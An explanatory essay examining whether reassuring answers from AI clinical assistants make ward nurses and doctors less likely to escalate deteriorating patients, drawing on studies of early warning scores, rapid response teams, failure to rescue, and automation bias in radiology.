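# Whether Reassuring AI Answers Make Clinicians Less Likely to Escalate Warning Signs

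## How hospitals escalate a deteriorating patient, and how often they fail

Escalation means calling a more senior clinician or a specialist team because a patient may be getting worse. On a general ward, a nurse or junior doctor usually makes this call, often at night and often because a few measurements have gradually worsened. Since the 1990s, hospitals have introduced scores, rules and emergency teams to make these calls more reliable. Ward staff can now also ask an AI assistant, a system built on a language model that answers clinical questions in prose. Whether a confident, reassuring answer makes them less likely to call is an open question. Judging what such an answer could change requires knowing how staff come to make the call and how often they already fail to.

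### One patient, one night

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman is on her second night after bowel surgery. At 10 p.m. all her vital signs are normal. At 2 a.m. a nurse walking past thinks she looks uncomfortable and checks them again. Her breathing rate has risen from 16 to 22 breaths a minute, and by 4:30 a.m. it is 26.

Before a deteriorating patient gets help, someone has to take her measurements, recognise them as a warning sign (any measurement, symptom or observation suggesting that a patient may be deteriorating), decide that she needs more than the ward can offer, and make the call. Whoever answers then has to respond.

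Much of the work of recognising deterioration now relies on an early warning score, a number computed from vital signs, and sometimes other data, that indicates when staff should escalate. Each vital sign is given points based on how far it is from a normal range, and the nurse or the software adds them up. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen, 2017) includes the version used by hospitals in and around Copenhagen, which is very similar to the UK's National Early Warning Score. Under that version, the patient's observations through the night score as follows, with the points in brackets.

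| Measurement | 22:00 | 02:00 | 04:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 (0) | 22 (2) | 26 (3) |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% (0) | 95% (1) | 93% (2) |
| Extra oxygen | no (0) | no (0) | no (0) |
| Temperature, °C | 37.2 (0) | 37.8 (0) | 38.2 (1) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 128 (0) | 118 (0) | 108 (1) |
| Pulse | 84 (0) | 96 (1) | 112 (2) |
| Consciousness | alert (0) | alert (0) | alert (0) |
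| **Total** | **0** | **4** | **9** |

The total determines what the protocol requires. At 0, the Copenhagen rules require only another set of measurements within 12 hours, so only the nurse's unease prompted the two o'clock reading. At 4, the nurse in charge must tell the on-call doctor, who must come and assess the patient. At 9, the on-call doctor must arrive within 15 minutes, and a senior doctor or the hospital's emergency team must be involved.

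Other hospitals use different thresholds. Under the UK score, a nurse must call a doctor when the total reaches 5 or any single vital sign scores 3 (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2014, *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*), so a British nurse would have had no duty to call at two o'clock. At Hospital Pedro Hispano in Portugal, staff call the emergency team when a single measurement passes an extreme limit, such as more than 36 breaths a minute, a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90 (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016, *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*). Even at half past four, with a score of 9, the invented patient meets none of these limits. She would qualify only under the last criterion, which covers any patient whose condition concerns the staff. That call would depend entirely on someone being worried, and a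 reassuring answer might remove the worry.

A patient can also get worse without their score rising. Petersen and colleagues point out that any breathing rate above 24 scores 3 points, so a jump from 25 to 44 would not raise the total.

Clinicians would use an AI assistant when recognising deterioration and deciding whether to escalate. At two o'clock the nurse might type in the operation and the measurements and ask whether they are worrying. A plausible reply is that pain and shallow breathing are common after abdominal surgery and that it is reasonable to repeat the measurements in a couple of hours. For most patients with those measurements, this may well be right. At half past four the junior doctor might ask about likely causes before deciding whether to wake the surgeon. The assistant can't count breaths or come to the bedside, but it can change what the person there believes. It is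 a different tool from an AI risk score, which computes an alarm from the patient's record without anyone asking.

### Failure to rescue

Suppose the patient has pneumonia, nobody treats it until the morning, and she dies. Researchers call this failure to rescue, meaning death after a complication that timely treatment might have reversed. The failure-to-rescue rate is the proportion of patients with a complication who die.

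Silber and colleagues coined the term "failure to rescue" in 1992 as a measure of potentially preventable deaths after surgical complications, according to *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications*. They studied 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who were admitted for routine gallbladder or prostate operations, and looked separately at who developed a complication and who died of one. Complications were associated mostly with patient characteristics. Death after a complication was associated more with the hospital and less with how ill the patient had been on admission, which is the reason for having the measure. *Failure to Rescue*, a primer by Tokareva and Romano (2025), says that many complications "are not preventable", but that a hospital should be able to find and treat them quickly.

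*Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009) is the best-known demonstration that hospitals differ more in how often patients die after a major complication than in how often those complications occur. The study ranked US hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate among 84,730 general and vascular surgery patients and split them into five groups. In the worst group 6.9% of patients died, compared with 3.5% in the best. Major complications were only slightly more common in the worst group (18.2% against 16.2%), and complications of all kinds were less common (24.6% against 26.9%). But among patients who had a major complication, 21.4% died in the worst group and 12.5% in the best.

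By a rough calculation from those figures, lowering the worst hospitals' death rate after a major complication to that of the best hospitals would prevent about 16 deaths per 1,000 patients. Lowering their rate of major complications to the best hospitals' rate, with everything else unchanged, would prevent about 4.

Phone calls may not account for all 16, because surviving a complication also depends on whether an intensive care bed is free, whether a surgeon can operate at night, and how well staff do their jobs once they arrive. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2025 review, reports pooled failure-to-rescue rates from 7.4% to 13.2%, depending on which complications count and how long researchers follow the patients. Still, patients can't get treatment for a complication that nobody notices or reports, so the call is one of the steps to examine.

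### Rapid response systems

Hospitals' main system for escalating care is the rapid response system, in which staff identify deteriorating ward patients and a critical-care team comes to treat them. AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue*, a review by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, divides the system into an afferent limb, in which someone such as a ward nurse recognizes the deterioration and calls the team, and an efferent limb, in which the team responds. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first such team in 1989 and called it a medical emergency team.

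The largest early trial of medical emergency teams, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005), had disappointing results. It randomised 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, the trial had two months of baseline measurement, four months of staff teaching and six months with the teams running. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

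Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the control hospitals. The main outcome did not differ significantly (5.31 per 1,000 compared with 5.86, p = 0.640), and neither did any of its three parts.

The MERIT result may mean that the teams have little effect, but there are other possible explanations. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%, so the trial may have tested a system that staff mostly didn't use. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell from baseline across the two groups combined, which left a smaller difference to find and too few events to find it with. The trial's results can't distinguish between these explanations. They didn't deter hospitals, however. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that all 12 hospitals that had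 introduced a team still had one in 2007, and that five of the 11 controls had added one by 2005.

Later reviews suggest that rapid response teams help, but do not establish it. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) is a draft evidence review for the international committee that advises on resuscitation. None of the three randomised trials it included, one of which was MERIT, showed a significant fall in cardiac arrests, but 39 of the 56 observational studies did.

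One of the three trials suggests a reason for that mismatch. The share of patients receiving resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61% after the system came in, but after adjustment for changes over time and differences between the groups, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference. Hospitals were improving in other ways during those years, and a before-and-after study without a control group would have attributed the whole fall to the new team.

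Allan and colleagues still suggest that hospitals consider such a system, a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. They also report that systems with more calls and more senior teams seem to do better. AHRQ considered only US studies and reviews from 2018 to mid-2023. It found no eligible randomised trial and concluded that the benefit may be large but the evidence for it is weak. Papers written in late 2025 still described the evidence differently. *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* describes increasing evidence for fewer deaths and arrests, while *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* says there is little evidence that early warning scores have made care much safer.

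Calling the team probably helps patients, so failing to call probably harms them. Nobody knows how large the effect is, so nobody can estimate how many deaths a given number of missed calls would cause.

### How often the call fails

Afferent limb failure occurs when a patient meets the criteria for escalation but staff call for help late or not at all. Published rates vary greatly, mostly because studies use different denominators.

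Barbosa and colleagues reviewed the emergency team's records at Hospital Pedro Hispano from January 2013 to July 2015. After excluding outpatients, very recent admissions and incomplete forms, they had 285 activations. In 63 of them (22.1%), the patient had met the criteria for calling the team more than 15 minutes before anyone called. The study left out patients who met the criteria but never got a call, so 22.1% probably understates how often calls are late or never made.

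*Early warning score challenges and opportunities in the care of deteriorating patients* (Petersen, 2018) describes a review of 144 serious adverse events at a Copenhagen hospital in the first half of 2013: 77 unplanned admissions to intensive care, 51 cardiac arrests and 16 unexpected deaths. Two reviewers found that staff had completely followed the escalation protocol in the 24 hours before only 12 of the events (8%). In five of those 12, the early warning score had stayed so low that the protocol required nothing beyond routine measurement.

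The 92% failure rate counts every case in which staff missed any step of the protocol, not just those in which nurses failed to call. One of those steps was the interval between measurements, which staff kept to in only 28 of the 144 cases. They called more reliably, telling the junior doctor about 75 of the 130 patients who scored 3 or more (58%). The charts showed an adequate response for 44 of 106 patients who scored 6 or more, and for 34 of 71 who scored 9 or more. At the top of the scale, where the protocol requires a senior doctor or the emergency team, about half the patients got the required response.

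The Copenhagen figures overstate how often escalation fails, whereas the Portuguese figures understate it. The Copenhagen review included only cases that ended badly, so it left out patients who got a prompt call and recovered. *Imperfect Implementation of an Early Warning Scoring System* (Niegsch, Fabritius and Anhøj, 2013) is a one-week study of 132 ordinary patients across twelve wards of another Danish hospital. Staff had observed and managed 58% of them according to the guidelines, which is far above 8% but still not very good.

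*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reports that across nine studies, between 21.4% and 57% of patients with documented calling criteria had a late or missed call. The definition of "late" ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

Many failures happen before anyone decides whether to escalate. Breathing rate, the first vital sign to change in the invented patient, is the one staff record least. In most of the studies Difonzo found on this, it appeared in only 14% to 17% of records. Another of the studies found that the score itself was wrong for 18.9% of patients. The Copenhagen nurses Petersen interviewed broadly agreed that it was fine to skip a set of measurements if the patient was asleep and seemed comfortable. An AI assistant that only answers questions does not affect these missed measurements.

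According to the interviews, nurses generally did not tell junior doctors about patients scoring 3 to 6, regardless of the protocol, and never called the emergency team because of the score alone. They called when they judged that the patient needed more care than their ward could give. Staff hold back for many reasons, including workload and fear of looking incompetent. If the score triggered the call automatically, a reassuring answer from an AI assistant would have little opportunity to affect escalation. But because staff decide whether to call, such an answer could influence their judgement.

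### Delay and death

Patients die more often when the call for help comes late. In one study that Difonzo reviews, a late call was associated with roughly double the odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 3.33). In a later analysis of the MERIT data, the odds ratio was 1.79. In a third study, 15% of patients with a late call died in hospital, compared with 8% of the rest.

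Delay probably harms patients, because infections spread, patients with failing lungs tire, and treatments that work at two in the morning may not work at six. But nobody can randomise patients to a late call for help, so all of these figures compare people who differ in other ways too.

The most awkward difference is that some of the patients were already dying. Staff may tolerate abnormal numbers for longer when they know that a patient has declined intensive treatment, or that the family and the doctors are moving towards comfort care. The call then comes late and the patient dies, but the delay did not cause the death. Barbosa and colleagues raise this about their own data, where 14.3% of the late-call patients had a documented limit on treatment, against 9.9% of the others. Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson (2016), in *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*,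 concede that nobody has worked out how much of the extra mortality comes from late or absent decisions about end-of-life care. *Integrating rapid response systems and patient centered goals of care discussions* (2026) notes that patients still often move to comfort measures almost as soon as they reach intensive care after a rapid response call.

Missed calls are also hard to count, because researchers can only identify one if someone recorded the abnormal measurement. Petersen cites a study in which missed or late calls were more common on wards with automatic monitoring (81%) than on ordinary wards (53%), even though the monitored wards documented vital signs far better. Staff on the monitored wards may have come to rely on the monitors, or better records may have revealed failures that went unrecorded elsewhere.

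The Portuguese study found no evidence of a difference in mortality at discharge between late calls and other calls (54.0% against 50.5%, p = 0.622), although its conclusion states that mortality was higher after a late call. With only 63 late calls, it isn't evidence that delay is harmless either. MERIT nearly tripled the number of calls without a measurable fall in bad outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each missed call roughly doubles the risk of death. Most likely, delay kills some patients and the raw odds ratios overstate how many.

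### False reassurance, and what would have happened anyway

Ward staff were finding reasons not to call for help long before they could consult a language model. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* observed nurses justifying their failure to act on abnormal measurements on the ground that "that is usual for the patient," which is sometimes true.

False reassurance is an answer or score that signals low concern about a patient who is deteriorating, however sound the reasoning behind it. "This is probably pain" is correct reassurance if the woman with the rising breathing rate has only pain, but false reassurance if she has pneumonia, even if pain was the best guess from what the nurse typed in.

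Correct reassurance is useful because needless calls take doctors away from other patients. The nurses in the study by Petersen and colleagues thought it unrealistic to tell a doctor about every medical patient with a raised score because there were so many, and Petersen adds that such calls rarely changed the treatment. An AI assistant that helped nurses avoid needless calls might make the ward safer. So a drop in calls after a hospital introduces an assistant would not by itself show harm, and one would also have to know which patients the missing calls were about.

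To judge whether a reassuring AI answer stopped a clinician from calling for help, one would also have to know whether the clinician would have called without it. Suppose a nurse reads a reassuring answer, doesn't call, and the patient collapses four hours later. The answer may not be the reason the nurse didn't call. Many nurses in Copenhagen in 2013 didn't call about a patient with a score of 4 either, and they had no AI assistant to consult.

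When a patient is deteriorating, an AI assistant's answer may make no difference, because the clinician would have called for help either way or stayed silent either way. The answer may also stop a clinician who would otherwise have called, which is the harm at issue, or prompt a call that the clinician would not otherwise have made, which is a benefit. Nobody can directly observe which of these happened, because in any given case the clinician either saw the answer or did not. No published study appears to have measured how often each outcome occurs when clinicians use AI assistants on wards.

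In the Copenhagen figures, 130 patients scored 3 or more before a serious event, and nurses called the junior doctor about only 75 of them. If every nurse had first asked an AI assistant, false reassurance could have prevented some of those 75 calls, and good answers could have prompted calls about some of the other 55 patients. If the assistant's answers had prevented eight calls and prompted eight others, the total would still have been 75. A hospital that tracked only the number of calls would have seen no change, even though nurses no longer called the doctor about eight of the original 75 patients.

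## The view that reassurance suppresses escalation

No direct measurements exist, so those who expect reassuring answers to suppress many calls argue mainly from older kinds of automation, where people check less and notice less when a usually reliable system reports no problem. They can also argue that when a patient is probably fine but might not be, modest reassurance lowers the clinician's estimate of the risk enough to prevent a call.

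### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a situation less because an automated system seems to be watching it. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both sets of experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Night shifts fit that description fairly well, and a nurse with a full bay has good reasons to spend less time on a patient about whom the AI has just given a reassuring answer.

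*Automation complacency*, a review of decision support in healthcare by Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), describes complacency as partly "learned carelessness". Each time the system is right, the user has a little less reason to check it, so a reliable system may make users more careless than an unreliable one. Experts are no less prone to this than amateurs. The review also cites a 2023 crossover trial in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of their remaining errors were linked to misleading AI output. The clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so asking ward staff whether an answer influenced them may not reveal much.

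Automation can lead people to make omission errors, where they miss something because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice. False reassurance can cause both. Suppose the nurse in the invented example asks only about the breathing rate, and the assistant replies that pain is the likely cause. If she then overlooks the pulse, which has risen from 84 to 96, she makes an omission error. If the assistant suggests repeating the measurements in two hours and she does that instead of telling the on-call doctor, which the Copenhagen protocol requires, she makes a commission error. The doctor is not told in either case. A second look at the patient might correct the omission error, but with the commission error the nurse has already seen the warning sign and accepted a harmless explanation for it.

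Complacency in the strict sense does not fit an AI assistant well. A bedside monitor runs all night, and staff can reasonably assume that it will sound an alarm. An assistant that only answers questions does not monitor patients, and most nurses presumably know that. If reassuring answers do suppress calls, they probably do so mainly through commission errors.

### The mammography experiments

Some of the earliest clinical evidence comes from breast screening in England. R2 ImageChecker was a program that marked possible cancers on mammograms. Its makers meant the marks to draw film readers' attention to areas they might overlook, and did not intend an unmarked film to be taken as a sign that there was no cancer. In a trial of 50 readers and 180 cases, the program had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests.

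In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers did when the program failed. The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the program had missed, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had missed 20 of the 30, marking only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in the other nine.

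Twenty readers from the trial reviewed the new set with the program's output. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, which was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to review the same cases without the program. The second group recalled 68%.

| What the program did | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
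| Marked only the wrong places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |
| Marked nothing (18 healthy women) | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers without any marks. Readers who had the program also did better on healthy women whose films it left unmarked, as one would expect if they took the absence of marks as a sign that there was no cancer.

The researchers did not randomise the readers, which seriously weakens the comparison, and they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the program also did 9 points worse on cancers that it had marked correctly, and false reassurance can't explain that. The difference may be chance, or those readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone. Subtracting the 9 points from the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers leaves about 16 points, a crude estimate of the effect of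 the missing marks. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on film, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with the program and 54% without it.

The readers had some reason to trust a film without marks. In each 60-case set from the original trial, the program had left only one or two cancers unmarked, along with six to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers. Many seem not to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

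Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could cause readers to miss a cancer. Readers may have stopped searching too early, or they may have seen the abnormality, been unsure about it, and decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. The researchers had found signs of something similar in the original trial, where readers who were unsure about a healthy woman tended to make better decisions with the program than without it. In those cases the reassurance was correct and spared women needless tests. The second mechanism matters more on the ward, because the nurse has already counted the breaths and only has to decide how to interpret the count.

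### Later experiments

The program from 2004 is long obsolete, but experiments with newer or simulated systems have found the same thing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the English screening programme interpret 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% to 39%. The readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in those cases, down from 0.47 to 0.44.

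Readers always did the round without AI first. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, they were right more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%), although following it would have made them less accurate. Perhaps they recalled fewer women of every kind in the second round, in which case the AI's misses can't account for the whole fall from 71% to 39%.

An explicit "normal" is closer to what an AI assistant would write than a missing mark is. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, labelled chest X-rays "Normal" or "Abnormal" and told radiologists that the labels came from an AI program, although the researchers had chosen them. Four X-rays from patients with lung cancer were wrongly labelled "Normal". Radiologists failed to ask for a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings of these X-rays without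 any label, and in 20.7% to 33.0% with the wrong label, depending on how the researchers presented the results. Each percentage is based on only about 20 readings, because five radiologists read the four X-rays. Wrong "Abnormal" labels also made the radiologists more likely to ask for needless scans.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Small errors can also mislead readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, a change plausible enough to escape notice.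 The least experienced readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of the altered cases.

Together these experiments are strong evidence that a machine's reassurance influences clinicians. They provide little evidence of how often it does harm, because the researchers put many errors in their test sets. The findings may also not carry over from reading images to working on a ward. A radiologist has to record a decision about every film, and recalling a woman is a routine option. On a ward, no call is made if the nurse does nothing, and calling means interrupting someone. Reassurance might therefore suppress a ward call more easily than a recall, but nobody has compared the two.

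### A threshold for calling

A simple model shows which patients are most exposed. Let *p* be the probability, as the nurse sees it, that the patient is deteriorating. A call about a patient who is fine wastes a doctor's time. Failing to call about a patient who is deteriorating costs much more. Calling is the better choice when *p* is above a threshold *t*:

*t* = cost of a needless call ÷ (cost of a needless call + cost of a missed case)

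If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless call, *t* is 10%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule to model radiologists' decisions. A sensible nurse roughly follows this rule without calculating it. She calls about patients who are probably fine, because missing a real case would be so much worse.

Suppose the nurse puts *p* at 20% (all the numbers in this example are invented). That is above 10%, so she is about to call, but first she asks the assistant, which replies that the measurements are not worrying. She believes that it recognises 80% of deteriorating patients (its sensitivity) and correctly gives reassurance for 80% of the others (its specificity).

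Of 1,000 patients like this one, 200 would be deteriorating. If the nurse is right about the assistant, it will wrongly reassure her in 40 of those cases and correctly reassure her in 640 of the other 800. Of the 680 patients with a reassuring answer, 40, or about 6%, are deteriorating. That is below the threshold, so she doesn't call.

But suppose the assistant recognises only 50% of deteriorating patients like this one. It then wrongly reassures her about 100 of the 200, so 100 of the 740 patients with a reassuring answer are deteriorating, or about 13.5%, and she should still call. The patient, the assistant's answer and the nurse's reasoning are the same in both cases. Her only mistake is to overestimate how often the assistant recognises this kind of patient. Given the harms assumed here for a missed deterioration and an unnecessary call, the reassurance justifies dropping the call only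 if the assistant's sensitivity is above about 64%.

In the model, if the nurse believes the 80% figures, a reassuring answer stops her from calling only when she starts with *p* between 10% and about 31%. Below that range she would not have called anyway, and above it she still calls. Reassurance could matter for the woman in the invented example at two o'clock, when her score is 4, but by half past four her score is 9 and she is probably too obviously ill for it to matter much.

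### Counting the same evidence twice

The assistant's answer will often partly repeat the nurse's own evidence, because the assistant's only information about the patient is what she typed. The calculation, however, was based on the assumption that the answer was new evidence.

Suppose the clinician would have put the risk at 38%, but lowered her estimate to 20% because the patient has no real fever. She types in the temperature with everything else, and the assistant replies that infection is less likely without a fever. If she treats this as a second opinion and lowers the odds by the same factor again, she arrives at 9% and decides not to call, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient.

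Economists call this correlation neglect, and there is evidence that clinicians are prone to it. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The radiologists and the AI were looking at the same image, but the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers was one in which they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its estimates did not improve their readings on average.

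*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what happens when people neglect the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Overlap is defined as the share of the AI's pieces of evidence that the human already has. At 100% overlap, an ideal user would give the AI's answer no weight, but a user who neglects the overlap gives it the same weight as at any other level. If that user also trusts the AI fully, a more capable AI can make their decisions less accurate once the overlap exceeds 50%.

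In their main model, the user chooses whichever answer seems more likely, so the threshold is 50%. Exaggerated certainty often does no harm there, because someone who goes from 80% to 91% sure that a patient is fine makes the same choice either way. But a clinician who calls when the risk is above 10% would no longer call, because the perceived risk has fallen from 20% to 9%. Double counting should therefore matter more for escalation than for most tasks where researchers have studied it.

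The argument has limits, because an assistant's answer can add evidence even without a new measurement. Kong and colleagues count general knowledge as evidence, along with facts about the case, and an assistant may know better than a new nurse what fast breathing after bowel surgery can mean. The nurse also has evidence that the assistant lacks, such as the look of the patient that made her check. That is a reason to give her own worry more weight when the two disagree. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues read X-rays better when they had the patient's history.

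People often give AI too little weight, which is a bigger problem for this view. The same radiologists did so even while they double counted. Kong and colleagues estimate that people answering multiple-choice questions with a language model's help gave its answers only about 28% of the ideal weight. If the nurse discounted the assistant that heavily, its "not worrying" would lower her estimate from 20% to about 14%, and she would still call. For reassurance to suppress many calls, nurses would have to trust the assistant much more than that, or start with estimates closer to the threshold.

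### Why prose might persuade more than a number

The results of these experiments may differ partly because the radiologists saw the AI's output in different forms. Those who gave the AI too little weight saw probabilities, while those who missed lung cancers in the study by Bernstein and colleagues saw the word "Normal". This is only a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways, but it is relevant to AI assistants, which answer in sentences.

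A nurse who sees an early warning score of 4 still has to work out why the patient is breathing fast, and she may keep worrying until she does. An AI answer such as "Pain and shallow breathing are common after abdominal surgery" gives her an explanation. It is more persuasive because it is true, even though it doesn't help her tell whether this patient has pneumonia. It also gives her something to write in the notes.

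An answer in prose can sound certain without stating a probability. A nurse who reads "this is very likely pain" has no obvious way to tell whether the chance of something worse is 2% or 15%. If the threshold for calling is 10%, she should call at 15% but not at 2%.

An explanation is also harder to check than a mark on an image. Sánchez points out that a radiologist can inspect the area the software has flagged, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A nurse who asks the AI may find that reasoning difficult.

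All of this is conjecture. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language encourages automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. In one experiment in the review, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so advice may not need to sound like a colleague's to mislead them. Unlike a score, a written answer can also include an instruction to call at once if the breathing rate reaches 25, which might lead the nurse to make a call she would not otherwise have made. Experiments with language models have begun to examine how clinicians respond to wrong answers.

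### When following the assistant is rational

Clinicians presumably should follow an adviser who is more accurate than they are. Alberdi and colleagues raised this objection to their own conclusions. The program in their study put marks on most healthy films, so the absence of marks was informative, and relying on it might have been reasonable.

In breast screening with modern AI, the objection seems right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking experiment, radiologists using AI spent less time looking at the unsuspicious parts of the breast and became more accurate. Low AI scores appeared to reassure them, according to DOTmed, a trade news site. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Although low scores presumably led some of the radiologists to miss cancers, AI-supported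 screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no higher with AI.

The same could be true on a ward. In the table below, the 1,000 invented patients each have a 20% risk, and one missed case counts as much as nine needless calls.

| | Call about everyone | Follow an assistant with 80% sensitivity | Follow an assistant with 50% sensitivity |
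|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients missed | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Needless calls | 800 | 160 | 160 |
| Total cost, in needless calls | 800 | 520 | 1,060 |
| Correct decisions | 20% | 80% | 74% |

With 80% sensitivity, following the assistant is better than calling about every patient, even though 40 deteriorating patients go without a call they would otherwise have had. Following it also avoids 640 needless calls, and counting only the missed calls or only the avoided ones would give a misleading picture of the assistant's effect. With 50% sensitivity, following it is worse than calling about every patient.

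Even then, the assistant is right far more often than a nurse who always calls (74% against 20%). But a needless call and a missed case lower accuracy equally, even though a missed case is worse. So besides being more accurate than the nurse, the assistant has to miss few enough cases, and the nurse must not count her own evidence again when she reads its answer.

The assistant also has to do this for the patients the nurse asks about. Suppose that two-thirds of deteriorating patients are obvious and the assistant recognises 95% of them, while the other third are subtle and it recognises 50%. An evaluation could then truthfully report an overall sensitivity of 80%. But nurses ask when they are unsure, so the sensitivity that matters to them may be much closer to 50%.

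Experience won't necessarily correct the mistake. In the example, about one in 20 reassuring answers would be wrong if the assistant's sensitivity is 80%, and about three in 20 if it is 50%. A nurse who got 20 such answers would struggle to tell which sensitivity the assistant had, even if she learned how every patient fared, and many of those who get worse will do so on someone else's shift. Hospitals can be slow to notice too. Hundreds of them in the United States adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which computes a risk of sepsis from patients' records, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

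## The view that AI support leads to more escalation

People who hold the opposing view point to calls that were never made, such as those about 55 patients in the Copenhagen figures. Some of the nurses may already have been worried but kept quiet because they expected the doctor to dismiss them, and a computer warning would have given them evidence to cite. Almost all the evidence for this view concerns scores rather than AI assistants, and in one of the main studies nurses calculated the score by hand.

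### A number to show the doctor

*Beyond statistical prediction* (2013) reports on 2011 interviews with 27 nurses and 30 physicians at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia about its early warning score. The hospital had introduced the score in 2010, and nurses calculated it on a paper form, usually every four hours. When a child's score reached 9, the guidelines prompted staff to call an emergency team, although any clinician could call the team about any concern. The researchers mainly chose clinicians for whom the score had recently failed. Of the 57, 23 had looked after a child whose deterioration the score had missed, and 24 a child with a false alarm.

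These clinicians had more reason than most to distrust the score, but they still valued it. Nurses often used it to get doctors to take them seriously. One nurse with three years' experience said doctors who thought a child was fine would reconsider when told the score was 8 or 9, and would accept that "It is not just you freaking out." A physician contrasted a nurse who calls with only a bad feeling and one who also has a score of 9. A senior resident said nurses were coming to residents more often than before the hospital had the score.

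Clinicians who treat adults describe the same thing. In *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance*, one nurse said doctors respond to night calls with "stop calling me". Another said a score of 5 "gives you the confidence" to demand an immediate review.

The Philadelphia score also made warning signs harder to ignore. A surgical nurse in the first year of practice said that people who want things to be okay can dismiss abnormal measurements, but having to write down a score makes them think again. Typing a patient's measurements into an AI assistant might have a similar effect, whatever the assistant replies.

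Interviews show only what people remember and believe, and nobody counted the calls the score prompted. The nine surgeons in the study hardly knew the score existed, and one surgical intern seems to have learned of it from the interviewer, so nurses would have had trouble using it to persuade them.

That could be a problem for AI assistants. A nurse in Philadelphia who quoted a score of 9 was also quoting the hospital's guidelines, but a nurse who tells a surgeon that an AI assistant suspects sepsis has no such rule to cite unless the hospital makes one. The surgeon also doesn't know what she typed. But an assistant can set out the findings and the reasons for concern for her to read out over the phone, which may persuade a doctor who would dismiss a number. No study in this section compares quoting a score with quoting an AI assistant.

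### A low score used against the nurse

If a high score helps a nurse persuade a doctor, a low score should make persuasion harder, and there is some direct evidence that it does. In *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring*, a nurse described telling doctors that a patient was not right and being told "his early warning score is zero he's fine". A low score did not necessarily end the discussion. When a patient seemed to be getting worse without reaching the threshold, nurses collected other clinical data to support their case.

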